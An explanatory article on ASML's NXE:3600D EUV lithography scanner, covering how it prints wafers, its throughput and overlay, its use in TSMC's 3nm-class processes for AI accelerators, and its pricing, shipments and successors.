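# The ASML NXE:3600D EUV Scanner and the Production of 3nm-Class AI Chips

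## What is the NXE:3600D, and how does it print a wafer?

The TWINSCAN NXE:3600D is a lithography scanner that prints the finest patterns on computer chips. It projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer one small area at a time, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes the machine and is the only company that sells EUV scanners. It announced the first shipment to a customer on 21 July 2021, with its second-quarter results (ASML, 2021).

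ASML sells the NXE:3600D for making 5nm and 3nm logic chips (processors) and the most advanced memory chips, according to its product page, *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*. The "nm" names are labels for generations of manufacturing process, called nodes, and don't measure any feature of the chip. Many current AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, are made on 3nm-generation processes. In *EUV Scanner Systems for High Volume Manufacturing*, the ASML engineer Goossens describes the NXE:3600D as commonly used for volume production of 3nm logic.

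A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above. To make each layer, a factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist, exposes it in a scanner, washes away either the exposed or the unexposed parts, and etches or deposits material where the wafer is bare. The pattern is on a mask, a plate that works much like a photographic negative. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes a lithography machine as essentially a projector. Its optics shrink the mask's pattern onto the wafer, and the machine then moves the wafer slightly and makes another copy. Each copy contains billions of features, and no method of drawing them one at a time is nearly as fast.

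Chipmakers reserve EUV for the finest layers and print many of the others on older scanners that use 193 nm deep ultraviolet light. Each layer must align with the one below it to within a nanometre or two, even though a different machine often printed that lower layer. Engineers call the alignment error "overlay".

How fine a pattern can get follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

R is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, and ASML gives its physical lower limit as 0.25 in *Rayleigh criterion equation*. For the NXE:3600D, λ / NA is 13.5 nm / 0.33, or 40.9 nm. ASML rates the machine's resolution at 13 nm, so k₁ is about 0.32. With k₁ at 0.25, the same optics would reach 10.2 nm.

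According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, the best 193 nm scanners reach an NA of 1.35 by projecting through a layer of water, and they print features of 38 nm, which works out at a k₁ of 0.27. EUV's finer resolution comes entirely from its shorter wavelength, because its optics collect a much narrower cone of light and its k₁ is further from the physical limit.

The 13 nm figure is a half-pitch, meaning that the lines and the gaps between them are each 13 nm wide and the pattern repeats every 26 nm. This is roughly the finest pattern the optics can print, and factories leave some margin by printing larger ones. In a 2022 summary of ASML's conference presentations, SemiWiki reported that the Belgian research centre Imec was still working on printing a 28 nm repeat in a single exposure, and that nobody had it in production.

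### From a tin droplet to the wafer

The machine makes its 13.5 nm light from tin because no lamp or laser supplies that wavelength at the power a factory needs. A generator fires molten droplets about 25 micrometres across at 70 metres per second, as ASML's *Light & lasers* describes, and a laser hits each one twice. The first, weaker pulse flattens the droplet into a pancake, and the second turns the pancake into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second, so successive droplets are 1.4 mm apart.

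Flattening the droplet into a thin disc gives the laser a larger target, and the disc reabsorbs less of its own light. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) reports that an early ASML source, measured without the first pulse, converted only about 1% of laser energy into EUV. By 2017, the average was about 5%. Even so, more than 20 kilowatts of laser power yielded about 200 watts of usable EUV. The German company TRUMPF builds the laser amplifier, which delivers over 30 kilowatts.

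A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector gathers the glow and sends it through a small opening called the intermediate focus. "Source power" means the power at that point. The collector is the mirror closest to the exploding tin. A flow of gas carries most of the debris away, but the collector still reflects less light with use. In *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a forum summary of an ASML talk, Chen reported a 10% drop after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of firing.

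From there on, only mirrors direct the light. Nearly every material absorbs EUV, including glass and air, so lenses won't work and the beam has to travel in a near-vacuum. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues, 2021) explains that ASML deliberately keeps hydrogen in the scanner at roughly 5 pascals, about a twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, because the EUV light splits and ionises the gas into products that clean the mirrors.

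Each mirror is coated with more than a hundred thin, alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. The faint reflections from these layers add up only near one wavelength and over a limited range of angles, which helps explain the choice of 13.5 nm. Van Schoot, Lok and colleagues explain in *The High NA EUV exposure tool* that below about 13 nm, light penetrates deeper into the coating and the usable band of wavelengths and angles narrows. At those wavelengths, the machine would lose source power and need larger optics.

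Even a good EUV mirror reflects less than 70% of the light. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) lists four mirrors in the illuminator, which shapes the beam and directs it at the mask, and six in the projection optics, which carry the image to the wafer. The mask is an eleventh mirror, with the pattern laid on top in a material that absorbs EUV. At 67% per reflection, ten mirrors pass about 2% of the light and eleven pass 1.2%. The measured loss between the source and the mask fits this rate well. With a 250-watt source, van de Kerkhof and colleagues report 50 watts at the mask, which is what four such mirrors would leave.

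The beam reaches the mask as a slightly curved strip about 11 cm wide and 1 cm high, so it lights only part of the pattern at a time. The mask slides through the strip while the wafer slides beneath the optics at a quarter of the speed, so that a 104 by 132 mm pattern on the mask becomes a 26 by 33 mm field on the wafer. Each scan takes about 100 milliseconds and about 5,000 pulses, according to van de Kerkhof and colleagues. The source then pauses while the stage moves to the next field for the next scan.

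Before exposing a wafer, the scanner must measure its exact position and the shape of its surface. The TWINSCAN design has two stages, so sensors can map the next wafer at a separate position while the beam exposes the current one. The stages then swap. Each wafer spends about two cycles inside the machine, but a finished one comes out every cycle.

### What "160 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm²" means

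ASML rates the NXE:3600D at 160 or more wafers per hour at a dose, or light energy per unit of wafer area, of 30 mJ/cm². At 160 wafers per hour, each wafer takes 22.5 seconds. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², so it receives about 21 joules, at an average power of just under 1 watt. Producing this light requires a laser of more than 20 kilowatts.

The rating also assumes a standard layout, which *High-NA EUV Progress and Outlook* (van Schoot, 2021) gives as 96 full-size fields. These cover 824 cm², more than the area of the wafer, so the fields at the rim must extend past its edge. The optics deliver about 25 joules per wafer, including the light that misses it.

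Comparing output at two doses gives a rough estimate of how much of the 22.5 seconds is spent on exposure, because exposure time grows with dose and the overhead (stepping between fields, swapping wafers) does not. For the older NXE:3400C, ASML specified minimum rates at 20 and 30 mJ/cm². For the NXE:3600D, van Schoot (2022) reported the rates reached at customers' sites in *High NA EUV*. The source powers in the table come from *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), which gives them as orders of magnitude only.

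| | NXE:3400C | NXE:3600D |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² | 170 | 180 |
| Wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² | 135 | 160 |
| Seconds per wafer at 20 mJ/cm² | 21.2 | 20.0 |
| Seconds per wafer at 30 mJ/cm² | 26.7 | 22.5 |
| Source power | about 250 W | about 350 W |

At 20 mJ/cm², the NXE:3600D probably runs into some limit other than dose, such as the top speed of its stages, and so gains little from the lower dose. On the NXE:3400C, raising the dose from 20 to 30 mJ/cm² added 5.5 seconds per wafer. If exposure time is proportional to dose, exposure at 30 mJ/cm² takes about 16.5 seconds and everything else about 10. The same calculation for the NXE:3600D gives 7.5 seconds of exposure and 15 of overhead. This is hard to believe, because the light would have to be more than twice as strong and the overhead 50% longer, although ASML says the newer machine has less overhead.

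A better estimate accounts for the more powerful light source. Raising the power from 250 to 350 watts would cut the 16.5 seconds of exposure to about 12, leaving 10 or 11 for overhead, so the NXE:3600D would be exposing for about half of each cycle. Van de Kerkhof and colleagues' figure of 100 milliseconds per field gives a similar 9.6 seconds for 96 fields, though they state no dose. This split is inferred and could be off by a few seconds either way.

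It also implies that about 2 watts, or roughly 0.6% of the source power, reach the wafer while the light is on. That is half of what would arrive if eleven mirrors were the only source of loss. Gas in the beam path and the trimming of the beam's edges presumably account for some of the difference.

A higher dose lowers output because the source power is fixed, so the wafer has to move more slowly through the strip of light. Scan speed depends on the ratio of source power to dose, but output falls less than proportionally as the dose rises because the overhead doesn't change. In van Schoot's 2021 model of a 0.33 NA scanner with a 500-watt source, output falls from 145 wafers per hour at 44 mJ/cm² to 100 at 79 mJ/cm². For the NXE:3600D, the estimates above suggest between 100 and 120 wafers per hour at 60 mJ/cm², twice the rated dose. The overhead also limits the benefit of stronger sources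 because, as Fomenkov and colleagues pointed out, stepping takes up a larger share of the time as the scan gets faster.

Chipmakers would use less light if they could, but an EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so a given dose contains far fewer photons. Van Schoot gives the example of a contact hole 10 nm wide exposed at 20 mJ/cm². About 1,000 photons fall on it, the resist absorbs 300, and perhaps 100 determine the position of the edge. A count of 100 fluctuates randomly by about 10, so some holes come out misshapen or fail to open. A higher dose makes the holes more uniform. In the resist tests that van Schoot showed in 2022, lines repeating every 26 nm needed 40 to 50 mJ/cm².

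So the rating is best read as a benchmark for comparing machines. Hosler made this point for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries in *Laser-produced plasma source productivity*, before the NXE:3400 arrived. Hosler's product wafers had 127 exposures at 40 mJ/cm², compared with 96 at 20 mJ/cm² for ASML's standard wafer at the time, and Hosler judged the product wafers about three times as demanding.

### Gains over the NXE:3400C

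When ASML shipped the first NXE:3600D, it promised 15% to 20% more productivity than the NXE:3400C and around 30% better overlay. The specifications are consistent with both claims. Throughput rose from 135 to 160 wafers per hour, a gain of 18.5%, although the gain is 10% over an NXE:3400C with an upgrade ASML sold to raise its throughput to 145. Matched-machine overlay, the error when a scanner aligns its pattern to a layer printed by another machine, fell by 27%, from 1.5 nm to 1.1 nm.

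Most of the changes behind these numbers were modest. Maas and colleagues list a stronger drive laser and better control of the plasma, which put more light on the wafer, and a faster exchange between the two stages, which cuts overhead. Flatter wafer clamps, a local chiller for the mask and a quicker sensor for optical errors all improve overlay and image quality. The new model prints faster and places patterns more accurately than the old one, but in principle it prints no finer, because the wavelength and the NA stayed the same.

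Published measurements come from ASML's own tests. In June 2021, van Schoot reported a matched-machine overlay of 1.1 nm, the specified limit. Line width varied across the wafer by 0.29 nm for dense 13 nm lines, where the specification allowed 0.7 nm. By June 2022, the best machine in factory acceptance had reached an overlay of 0.8 nm in both directions. Overlay is worse on real chips because the wafer warps and other process steps add errors, and ASML's target there was 1.7 nm.

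ASML (2021) reported in October that the NXE:3600D had reached a record 160 wafers per hour at customers' sites, three months after the first shipment. This figure comes from the vendor, and it is a peak rate, which is a poor guide to throughput in an ordinary shift. By mid-2022 ASML had measured 178 wafers per hour at the same dose in its factory, and it later measured 185 with a more reflective collector.

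The NXE:3600D also improved on the previous model in availability, the share of time a scanner is ready to work. SemiWiki's summary put its availability at about 93% in early 2022, compared with a little under 90% for ASML's EUV scanners as a group and about 95% for mature deep ultraviolet machines.

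## How do 3nm-class factories use EUV to make AI chips?

A 3nm wafer gets about 70 layers of lithography. About 20 use EUV, and older deep ultraviolet scanners print the rest. Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave these round figures in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. The EUV layers include the contacts to the transistors, the lowest levels of wiring, and the vias between levels. Higher up, the wires are wider and farther apart, so cheaper machines can print them.

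### EUV layers in TSMC's N3 family

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms, calls its 3nm processes the N3 family. The original N3, also known as N3B, entered volume production at Fab 18 in Tainan in December 2022. *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* (Shilov, 2023) cites analysts' estimates that the original N3 uses up to 25 EUV layers. Its successor, N3E, uses up to 19.

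Some of N3's patterns were too fine for a single exposure, so TSMC split them over two. In double patterning, the factory prints and etches half of the lines or holes, coats the wafer again, and returns it to the scanner to print the other half in the gaps. Any misalignment between the two halves makes the spacing uneven. N3E eliminates EUV double patterning by making the tightest patterns slightly coarser.

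This made N3E less dense than N3. TSMC advertised N3 as having 1.7 times the logic density of its 5nm process, N5, and N3E as having 1.6 times. The density of SRAM, the fast memory that chips carry alongside their logic, improved less. An SRAM cell takes up 0.0199 square micrometres in N3 and 0.021 in N3E, and the N3E cell is no smaller than the one in N5. For a typical chip that mixes logic, memory and analog circuits, Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, put N3E's overall density at only 1.3 times that of N5.

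Most customers still preferred N3E, and Apple was N3's only major customer. N3 was expensive and had poor yields, meaning too many chips on each wafer were faulty. The two processes also have different design rules, so a chip designed for one needs reworking for the other.

| | Volume production | EUV layers (estimates) | EUV double patterning | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3 (N3B) | December 2022 | up to 25 | yes | 1.7 times N5 (logic) |
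| N3E | late 2023 | up to 19 | no | 1.6 times N5 (logic) |
| N3P | planned for late 2024 | probably as N3E | probably none | 1.04 times N3E (mixed chip) |
| N3X | planned for 2025 | probably as N3E | probably none | same as N3P |

N3P is an "optical shrink" of N3E. TSMC adjusted the scanners' optics to print the same design 2% smaller in each direction, which gives the 4% gain in density. Because N3P keeps N3E's design rules, it very likely uses the same EUV layers, though this is an inference. N3X has the same density as N3P and tolerates higher voltages, but leaks much more current. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC*, quotes a company executive who expected most new N3 designs to use N3P.

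The figure of 25 for the original N3 probably counts exposures, not layers. In a December 2022 conference paper, which Patel and Ahmad quote, TSMC says N3E replaces double EUV patterning with single patterning on three critical layers. Printing a layer once instead of twice removes an exposure but doesn't change the number of layers. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) interprets the three layers as including both lines and vias, so the change saves six exposures and reduces the total from 25 to 19. Patel and Ahmad also count six, on the contacts, three metal levels and two via levels.

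This affects how much scanner time each wafer needs. At the NXE:3600D's rated 160 wafers per hour, one EUV pass (a single exposure of the whole wafer) takes 22.5 seconds. With one pass for each layer in the estimates, an N3 wafer needs 9.4 minutes and an N3E wafer 7.1. If the 25 were in fact layers, and six of them needed a second exposure, an N3 wafer would need 31 passes, or 11.6 minutes.

An N3E wafer needs 9.5 to 11.4 minutes of scanner time at the 100 to 120 wafers per hour estimated earlier for twice the rated dose. Patel uses a working rate of 75 wafers per hour, which raises the time to about 15 minutes.

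These minutes determine how many scanners a factory must buy. In 2022, TSMC planned to make 30,000 N3 wafers a month in Arizona, which would take 570,000 EUV passes at 19 per wafer. Five scanners could do that if they ran at the rated speed without stopping. At Patel's 75 wafers per hour, with the machines running 90% of the time, the factory would need twelve.

WikiChip Fuse reports that the tightest wires in N3E repeat every 23 nm, but ASML rates its 0.33 NA scanners for repeats of 26 nm or more, so these wires would be hard to print with single exposures alone. TSMC may print a coarser set of lines in one exposure and then use deposition and etching to turn each line into two. This technique, called self-aligned double patterning, doubles the lines without a second EUV exposure.

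### The accelerators on N3

Almost every major designer of AI accelerators has chosen the N3 family for at least part of a current chip. The table gives analysts' attributions from *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, March 2026). For some chips, the report names only the N3 family.

| Accelerator | Designer | TSMC process |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin | Nvidia | N3P |
| TPU v7 | Google | N3E |
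| Trainium3 | Amazon | N3P |
| MI350X | AMD | N3 family |
| MI400 | AMD | N2 for the compute dies, N3 family for supporting dies |
| MTIA | Meta | N3 family, in low volume |

Google adopted N3 early. Its TPU v7 was already in production in 2025, and the next generation stays on N3. Nvidia moved to 3nm later, with Rubin. Its previous accelerator, Blackwell, uses a 5nm-generation process called 4NP, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to outsell Rubin throughout 2026. AMD's MI400 is already partly beyond 3nm, because its compute dies use TSMC's 2nm process, N2.

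Accelerators also create demand for other N3 chips. Nvidia's Vera processor, which works alongside Rubin, uses N3P, and several of the switches that connect accelerators use N3. Kindig (2026), writing for investors, lists Microsoft among the companies whose processors for AI servers are adding to the demand. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) includes the base dies of high-bandwidth memory among N3's uses. These chips sit at the bottom of the memory stacks beside an accelerator.

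### How N3 capacity moved from phones to AI

N3 began as a process for phones and personal computers. Apple used it for iPhone and Mac processors, Qualcomm and MediaTek for phone chips, and Intel for two families of PC processors. Patel's claim that Apple still took "the vast majority" of 3nm production in 2025 looks too high. N3 brought in 23% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of that year (TSMC, 2025). *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong et al., 2026) estimates that Apple accounted for 20% of TSMC's revenue from all processes in 2025. To buy the vast majority of N3 production, Apple would have had to devote nearly all of its spending at TSMC to N3.

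AI has since become the main use of N3. Chiam and colleagues estimated that it would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, counting accelerators, their host processors and networking chips. In their model, the share rises to 86% in 2027 as phone makers move to N2 or fail to get the wafers they want. The 2027 figure is much less certain because it depends on customers' plans and on how many wafers TSMC can add.

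TSMC's accounts point the same way, although they don't show AI's share of N3 directly. They report N3's share of wafer revenue, and separately the share of total revenue from "high-performance computing", a category that includes AI accelerators but also ordinary processors. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report with a transcript of TSMC's October 2026 results call, gives the latest figures:

| | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q3 2026 |
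|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC revenue | $33.1 billion | $35.9 billion | $46.7 billion |
| N3 share of wafer revenue | 23% | 25% | 33% |
| High-performance computing share of revenue | – | 61% | 68% |
| Smartphone share of revenue | – | 26% | 21% |

Multiplying N3's share by total revenue suggests that quarterly N3 sales roughly doubled in a year, from about $7.6 billion to about $15.4 billion. Smartphone revenue still grew by 10% in the third quarter of 2026, even though phones' share of TSMC's revenue fell.

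Phone makers still use a large number of N3 wafers, which Chiam and colleagues estimate at about 437,000 in 2026. If TSMC moved a quarter of these to AI chips, it could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, provided there was enough memory and packaging capacity.

TSMC has commercial reasons to favour AI customers. Accelerators are large, expensive chips, and Patel says TSMC earns higher margins on them than on phone chips. He says order timing also mattered. Nvidia made firm commitments well before Google and Amazon did, and when Google asked for much more capacity late in 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5% to 10% extra for 2026. Patel also says TSMC would rather use wafers for Amazon's general-purpose processors than for Amazon's accelerators, because it sees steadier demand for the processors. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, denied in April 2026 that the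 company plays favourites. The two accounts are compatible if capacity went mostly to the customers who ordered early.

TSMC is also expanding N3 capacity, which is unusual for a process this old. Wei said in April that the company historically stopped adding capacity to a process once it had reached its target. TSMC now plans new 3nm factories in Tainan for the first half of 2027, in Arizona for the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan for 2028. In October it added another Tainan factory to these plans, for the first half of 2028. ASML (2026) reported in July that its customers were still investing in 3nm capacity for the latest AI accelerators, and were also adding 5nm and 4nm capacity for other chips that AI systems need.

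### Samsung and Intel

TSMC makes all the main accelerator families, so few, if any, are made on the comparable processes at Samsung and Intel. Samsung was the first chipmaker to put EUV into production, and it started making 3nm chips in mid-2022, a few months before TSMC. It also moved to a newer gate-all-around transistor, in which the gate surrounds the channel and so controls the current better. TSMC kept the older fin-shaped transistor for the whole N3 family and switched to gate-all-around with N2.

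Despite both head starts, Samsung didn't win the large AI orders. Its recent successes include Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, whose production it shares with TSMC, and a place in Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Chiam and colleagues mention these successes without naming the process, so they aren't evidence that Samsung makes accelerators at 3nm.

Intel's nearest equivalents are Intel 4 and its refinement, Intel 3. Intel 4, formerly called Intel's 7nm process, was the company's first to make full use of EUV, according to van Gerven's *First commercial EUV tool is being installed on European soil*. The new name has some technical basis, since WikiChip Fuse calculates that Intel 4's high-performance logic is about as dense as the fastest, least dense version of TSMC's N3E logic. TSMC also offers much denser logic, and its SRAM cells are smaller, at 0.021 square micrometres compared with Intel's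 0.024.

Intel uses Intel 3 mainly for its Xeon 6 server processors. These can run in AI servers, but they are general-purpose chips, not accelerators. Intel uses TSMC's N3 for some of its PC processors, Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake.

The shortage at TSMC could change this. TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) described TSMC's 3nm capacity as fully booked through 2026 and 2027, with some major customers considering Samsung and Intel instead. But any that switch may skip 3nm. According to Kindig, Intel is courting AI customers with its newer 18A and 14A processes.

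### Which scanners print these chips?

TSMC's share of all EUV scanners installed at ASML's customers rose from 42% in 2019 to 56%, according to *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (Shilov, 2024). The article's text dates the 56% figure to 2024, but its table dates it to 2023. Over the same period, TSMC's number of EUV scanners grew tenfold and its output of EUV wafers grew thirtyfold.

TSMC attributes part of that gain to doubling each scanner's daily wafer output. It adjusted the dose and the resist, and developed longer-lasting pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the mask. The figures aren't quite consistent, since ten times the scanners at twice the output would give twenty times the wafers. Some are probably loosely rounded or measured in different ways.

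Many NXE:3600Ds are very likely at TSMC's Fab 18, printing layers of Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's accelerators. None of the evidence above shows which scanner models TSMC uses for N3, and chipmakers rarely say which scanner prints which chip, so this inference is based on timing and on ASML selling the NXE:3600D for 3nm logic. ASML shipped the first one 17 months before N3 entered volume production. TSMC dedicated three phases of Fab 18 to N3 and would have been equipping them in that period, when the NXE:3600D was ASML's newest EUV scanner.

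NXE:3600D scanners are unlikely to print every EUV layer on 3nm wafers. TSMC is converting 5nm equipment in Tainan to make 3nm chips, and N5 was in volume production by early 2020, more than a year before the first NXE:3600D shipped. If the conversion includes scanners from those first lines, older models now print N3 layers too. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC also sends some N3 wafers to other factories for certain layers, to free up capacity. The factories due to open in 2027 and 2028 will presumably get newer scanners. A single Rubin wafer, with about 19 EUV passes, could therefore go through several generations of scanner.

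Outside TSMC, the best clue to which scanner model a factory uses comes from Intel's Fab 34 in Leixlip, Ireland, which makes chips on Intel 4. Evertiq's *An ASML EUV system arrives at Intel's fab in Ireland* repeats Intel's description of the first scanner there, which prints features as small as 13 nm and aligns them to just over 1 nm. Every recent 0.33 NA model has the 13 nm resolution, so only the alignment figure helps identify the machine. That figure is closer to the NXE:3600D's specified matched-machine overlay of 1.1 nm than to the NXE:3400C's 1.5 nm. But "just over 1 nm" is publicity language and could refer to a different measure of overlay. There was also talk at the time that Intel had moved the machine from its development site in Oregon, which would make an older model more likely.

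## What did it cost, how many were delivered, and what replaced it?

ASML doesn't publish a price list, but figures from its April 2021 results call imply a price of about €160 million to €167 million for the NXE:3600D. ASML (2021) gave €145 million as the typical price of the older NXE:3400C and expected the new model to sell for 10% to 15% more. The exact price depended on the options each customer ordered. ASML had earlier expected the NXE:3400C to average €130 million, but customers chose more options than it had planned for.

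Later sales fit this estimate. ASML (2024) reported €1.8 billion in sales from 11 EUV systems in the first quarter of 2024, or about €164 million each. Most were probably NXE:3600Ds, as the successor model was only then arriving. SemiAnalysis wrote in March 2023 that an EUV scanner's price was approaching $170 million, or a little under €160 million at the time.

heise online's *Lithography systems* lists a price of €170 million to €200 million for a normal EUV scanner, the type that includes the NXE:3600D, and about €350 million for a High-NA scanner, a newer type whose optics have an NA of 0.55. The High-NA price was roughly $380 million at 2024 exchange rates, and some accounts mistakenly give that figure for the NXE:3600D.

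An NXE:3600D bought for €163 million and written off over five years would cost about €65 per EUV pass if it exposed half a million wafers a year. Maas and colleagues report that 51 of ASML's EUV scanners each exposed more than that in 2022. The scanner cost, excluding service, masks and resist, would be roughly €1,200 for a wafer made on TSMC's N3E process, which takes about 19 EUV passes.

### Systems shipped and systems recognised

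ASML counts EUV deliveries in two ways. A system is "shipped" when it leaves the factory and "recognised" when ASML books the revenue, after the scanner passes its acceptance tests. ASML used to finish most of these tests before shipping. During the chip shortage of 2021, customers wanted their machines sooner, so ASML began to skip some factory tests and complete them at the customer's site. ASML (2022) calls this a fast shipment, and it can delay a scanner's revenue until the next quarter or year. In the second quarter of 2021, ASML shipped ten EUV systems and recognised nine (ASML, 2021). Two of the ten had skipped the factory test and were not yet recognised, while one shipped in the previous quarter had now passed at the customer's site.

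The 2021 and 2022 shipment figures in the table come from Maas and colleagues, and the other figures come from ASML's results. Revenue for 2023 and 2024 is calculated from the yearly changes ASML reported.

| | Shipped | Recognised | EUV system revenue | Average, all EUV | Average, low-NA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 42 | 42 | €6.3 billion | €150 million | €150 million |
| 2022 | 54 | 40 | €7.0 billion | €176 million | €176 million |
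| 2023 | about 40 (inferred) | 53 | about €9.1 billion | €172 million | €172 million |
| 2024 | – | 44, including 2 High-NA | about €8.3 billion | €190 million | €188 million |
| 2025 | – | 48, including 4 High-NA | €11.6 billion | €242 million | €237 million |
| 2026 (expected) | about 65 low-NA | – | over €16.8 billion | – | – |

The two counts differ most in 2022, when ASML shipped 14 more systems than it recognised. The 53 systems recognised in 2023 include those 14, so ASML shipped only 39 that year, plus any still awaiting acceptance at the end of it. News reports often mix up the two counts. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* gives 44 EUV scanners shipped in 2024 and 48 in 2025, but these are the numbers recognised.

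The 2025 average of €242 million is a poor guide to the price of an NXE:3600D because most of the rise since 2023 comes from its more expensive successor, the NXE:3800E. ASML's *Financial performance* for 2024 shows €465 million of High-NA revenue, and ASML's *Financial performance* for 2025 shows that this revenue rose by about €0.7 billion. The four High-NA machines included in the 2025 average raise it by only €5 million.

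A fully equipped NXE:3800E probably costs even more than €237 million, because ASML shipped the early ones below full specification, upgraded them later, and books field upgrades separately from system sales. The range of €170 million to €200 million given by heise online therefore looks too low for a new NXE:3800E, though it is close to what the NXE:3600D cost.

### How many were NXE:3600Ds?

ASML splits its EUV sales into low-NA and High-NA but not into individual models, so the number of NXE:3600Ds has to be estimated.

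| | Low-NA systems | Probable NXE:3600Ds |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 42 shipped | 20–27 |
| 2022 | 54 shipped | 54 |
| 2023 | about 40 shipped | 38–45 |
| 2024 | 42 recognised | 18–30 |
| 2025 | 44 recognised | 0–15 |
| 2026 | about 65 expected to ship | 5–20 |
| Total | | about 135–190 |

The delivery estimates for 2021 to 2023 are fairly firm. ASML shipped a handful of NXE:3600Ds in the second quarter of 2021 and said they would make up the "vast majority" of its EUV shipments in the second half, which totaled 25 systems. It planned to ship no other EUV model in 2022. The NXE:3800E began shipping around March 2024, so nearly all the EUV systems delivered in 2023 must have been NXE:3600Ds too.

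After that, the estimate depends on how quickly customers switched to the NXE:3800E. In October 2024, ASML (2024) said the newer model would make up most of that quarter's shipments, which suggests the NXE:3600D still had a large share earlier in the year. The range for 2025 is little more than a guess.

ASML was still selling the NXE:3600D in 2026, five years after its launch. On the July results call (ASML, 2026), an analyst asked whether demand for 3nm chips would keep the model in production. Roger Dassen, the finance chief, replied that it was sold out and that production would essentially end in 2026, with perhaps one or two machines slipping into 2027. He had also mentioned "quite some" of them in the first half of the year. The call transcript is garbled where he gives the reason, but he seems to refer to a component made specially for this model, probably the projection optics from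 the German company Zeiss. In a video interview published the same day, ASML (2026) gave a total of about 65 low-NA systems for the year but no breakdown by model.

If the estimate is right, the NXE:3600D makes up a third to a half of the roughly 370 low-NA scanners ASML will have shipped by the end of 2026, counting from the NXE:3400B.

### Paying for wafer capacity

ASML sets prices according to a scanner's value to the customer, which it has mainly measured by how many wafers the machine can print. It calls this value-based pricing. In 2021, Peter Wennink, then chief executive, told analysts that customers were effectively buying wafer capacity. Each NXE:3600D would produce about 18% more than an NXE:3400C, he said, so the 55 systems ASML planned to build in 2022 would do the work of 65 older machines.

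Prices have risen closely in line with throughput, and chipmakers have paid about €1 million for each wafer per hour of rated capacity across three generations of scanner. An NXE:3400C at €145 million cost €1.07 million per wafer per hour. The NXE:3600D cost between €1.00 million and €1.04 million, so buyers kept a small part of the gain in throughput. Dividing the average price of a low-NA system in 2025 by the NXE:3800E's 220 wafers per hour gives €1.08 million. This figure is rough, because the average may include some older models and leaves out later upgrades.

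ASML therefore earns more revenue from faster machines without selling more units. According to ASML's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the company expected its advanced customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024, from about the same number of systems sold at a higher average price.

*ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools* (Shilov, 2026) describes a plan to charge for all of a new scanner's advantages, whereas existing pricing was based on productivity. Dassen told analysts in July 2026 that scanners were worth more to customers in the current market, which gave ASML more flexibility on price than before. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) linked his comments to a same-day report that ASML planned to raise prices across its equipment despite resistance from TSMC, its largest customer.

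According to 杨 in *报道：ASML计划上调光刻机价格，台积电表示反对*, that report came from the technology news site The Information, which cited unnamed sources. The article also quotes analysts at RBC Capital Markets, who thought strong results at TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had created the right conditions for a price increase.

Shilov (2026), in *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*, puts the potential cost to TSMC in the billions. Reaching that total would take either a steep price increase or a large number of scanners. A 10% rise on a €237 million scanner adds about €24 million, so TSMC would have to buy about 42 scanners to pay an extra €1 billion.

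ASML (2026) said it had completed its pricing talks with key customers by October, and that the effect would begin to show during 2027 and be complete from 2028. It didn't disclose the size of the increase or say whether TSMC had won any concessions.

### The low-NA successors

The NXE:3800E has the same resolution as the NXE:3600D, but it is faster and aligns layers more accurately. The table's overlay figures for the High-NA models are targets from ASML's 2023 roadmap.

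| Model | NA | First shipments | Wafers per hour | Matched-machine overlay | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | 0.33 | 2021 | 160 | 1.1 nm | last units being delivered |
| NXE:3800E | 0.33 | about March 2024 | 195 at launch, then 220, now 230 | 0.9 nm | main production model |
| NXE:3800F | 0.33 | planned for 2027 | 260 | – | in development |
| EXE:5000 | 0.55 | by 2024 | about 110 | 1.1 nm | research and development |
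| EXE:5200B | 0.55 | July 2025 | 175 | under 0.8 nm | entering production |

Most of the NXE:3800E's extra speed comes from a stronger light source and faster mechanics. Maas and colleagues list a more powerful laser, more tin droplets per second, quicker wafer and mask stages, and a faster wafer handler. In development, the source exceeded 500 watts, compared with about 350 watts in the NXE:3600D.

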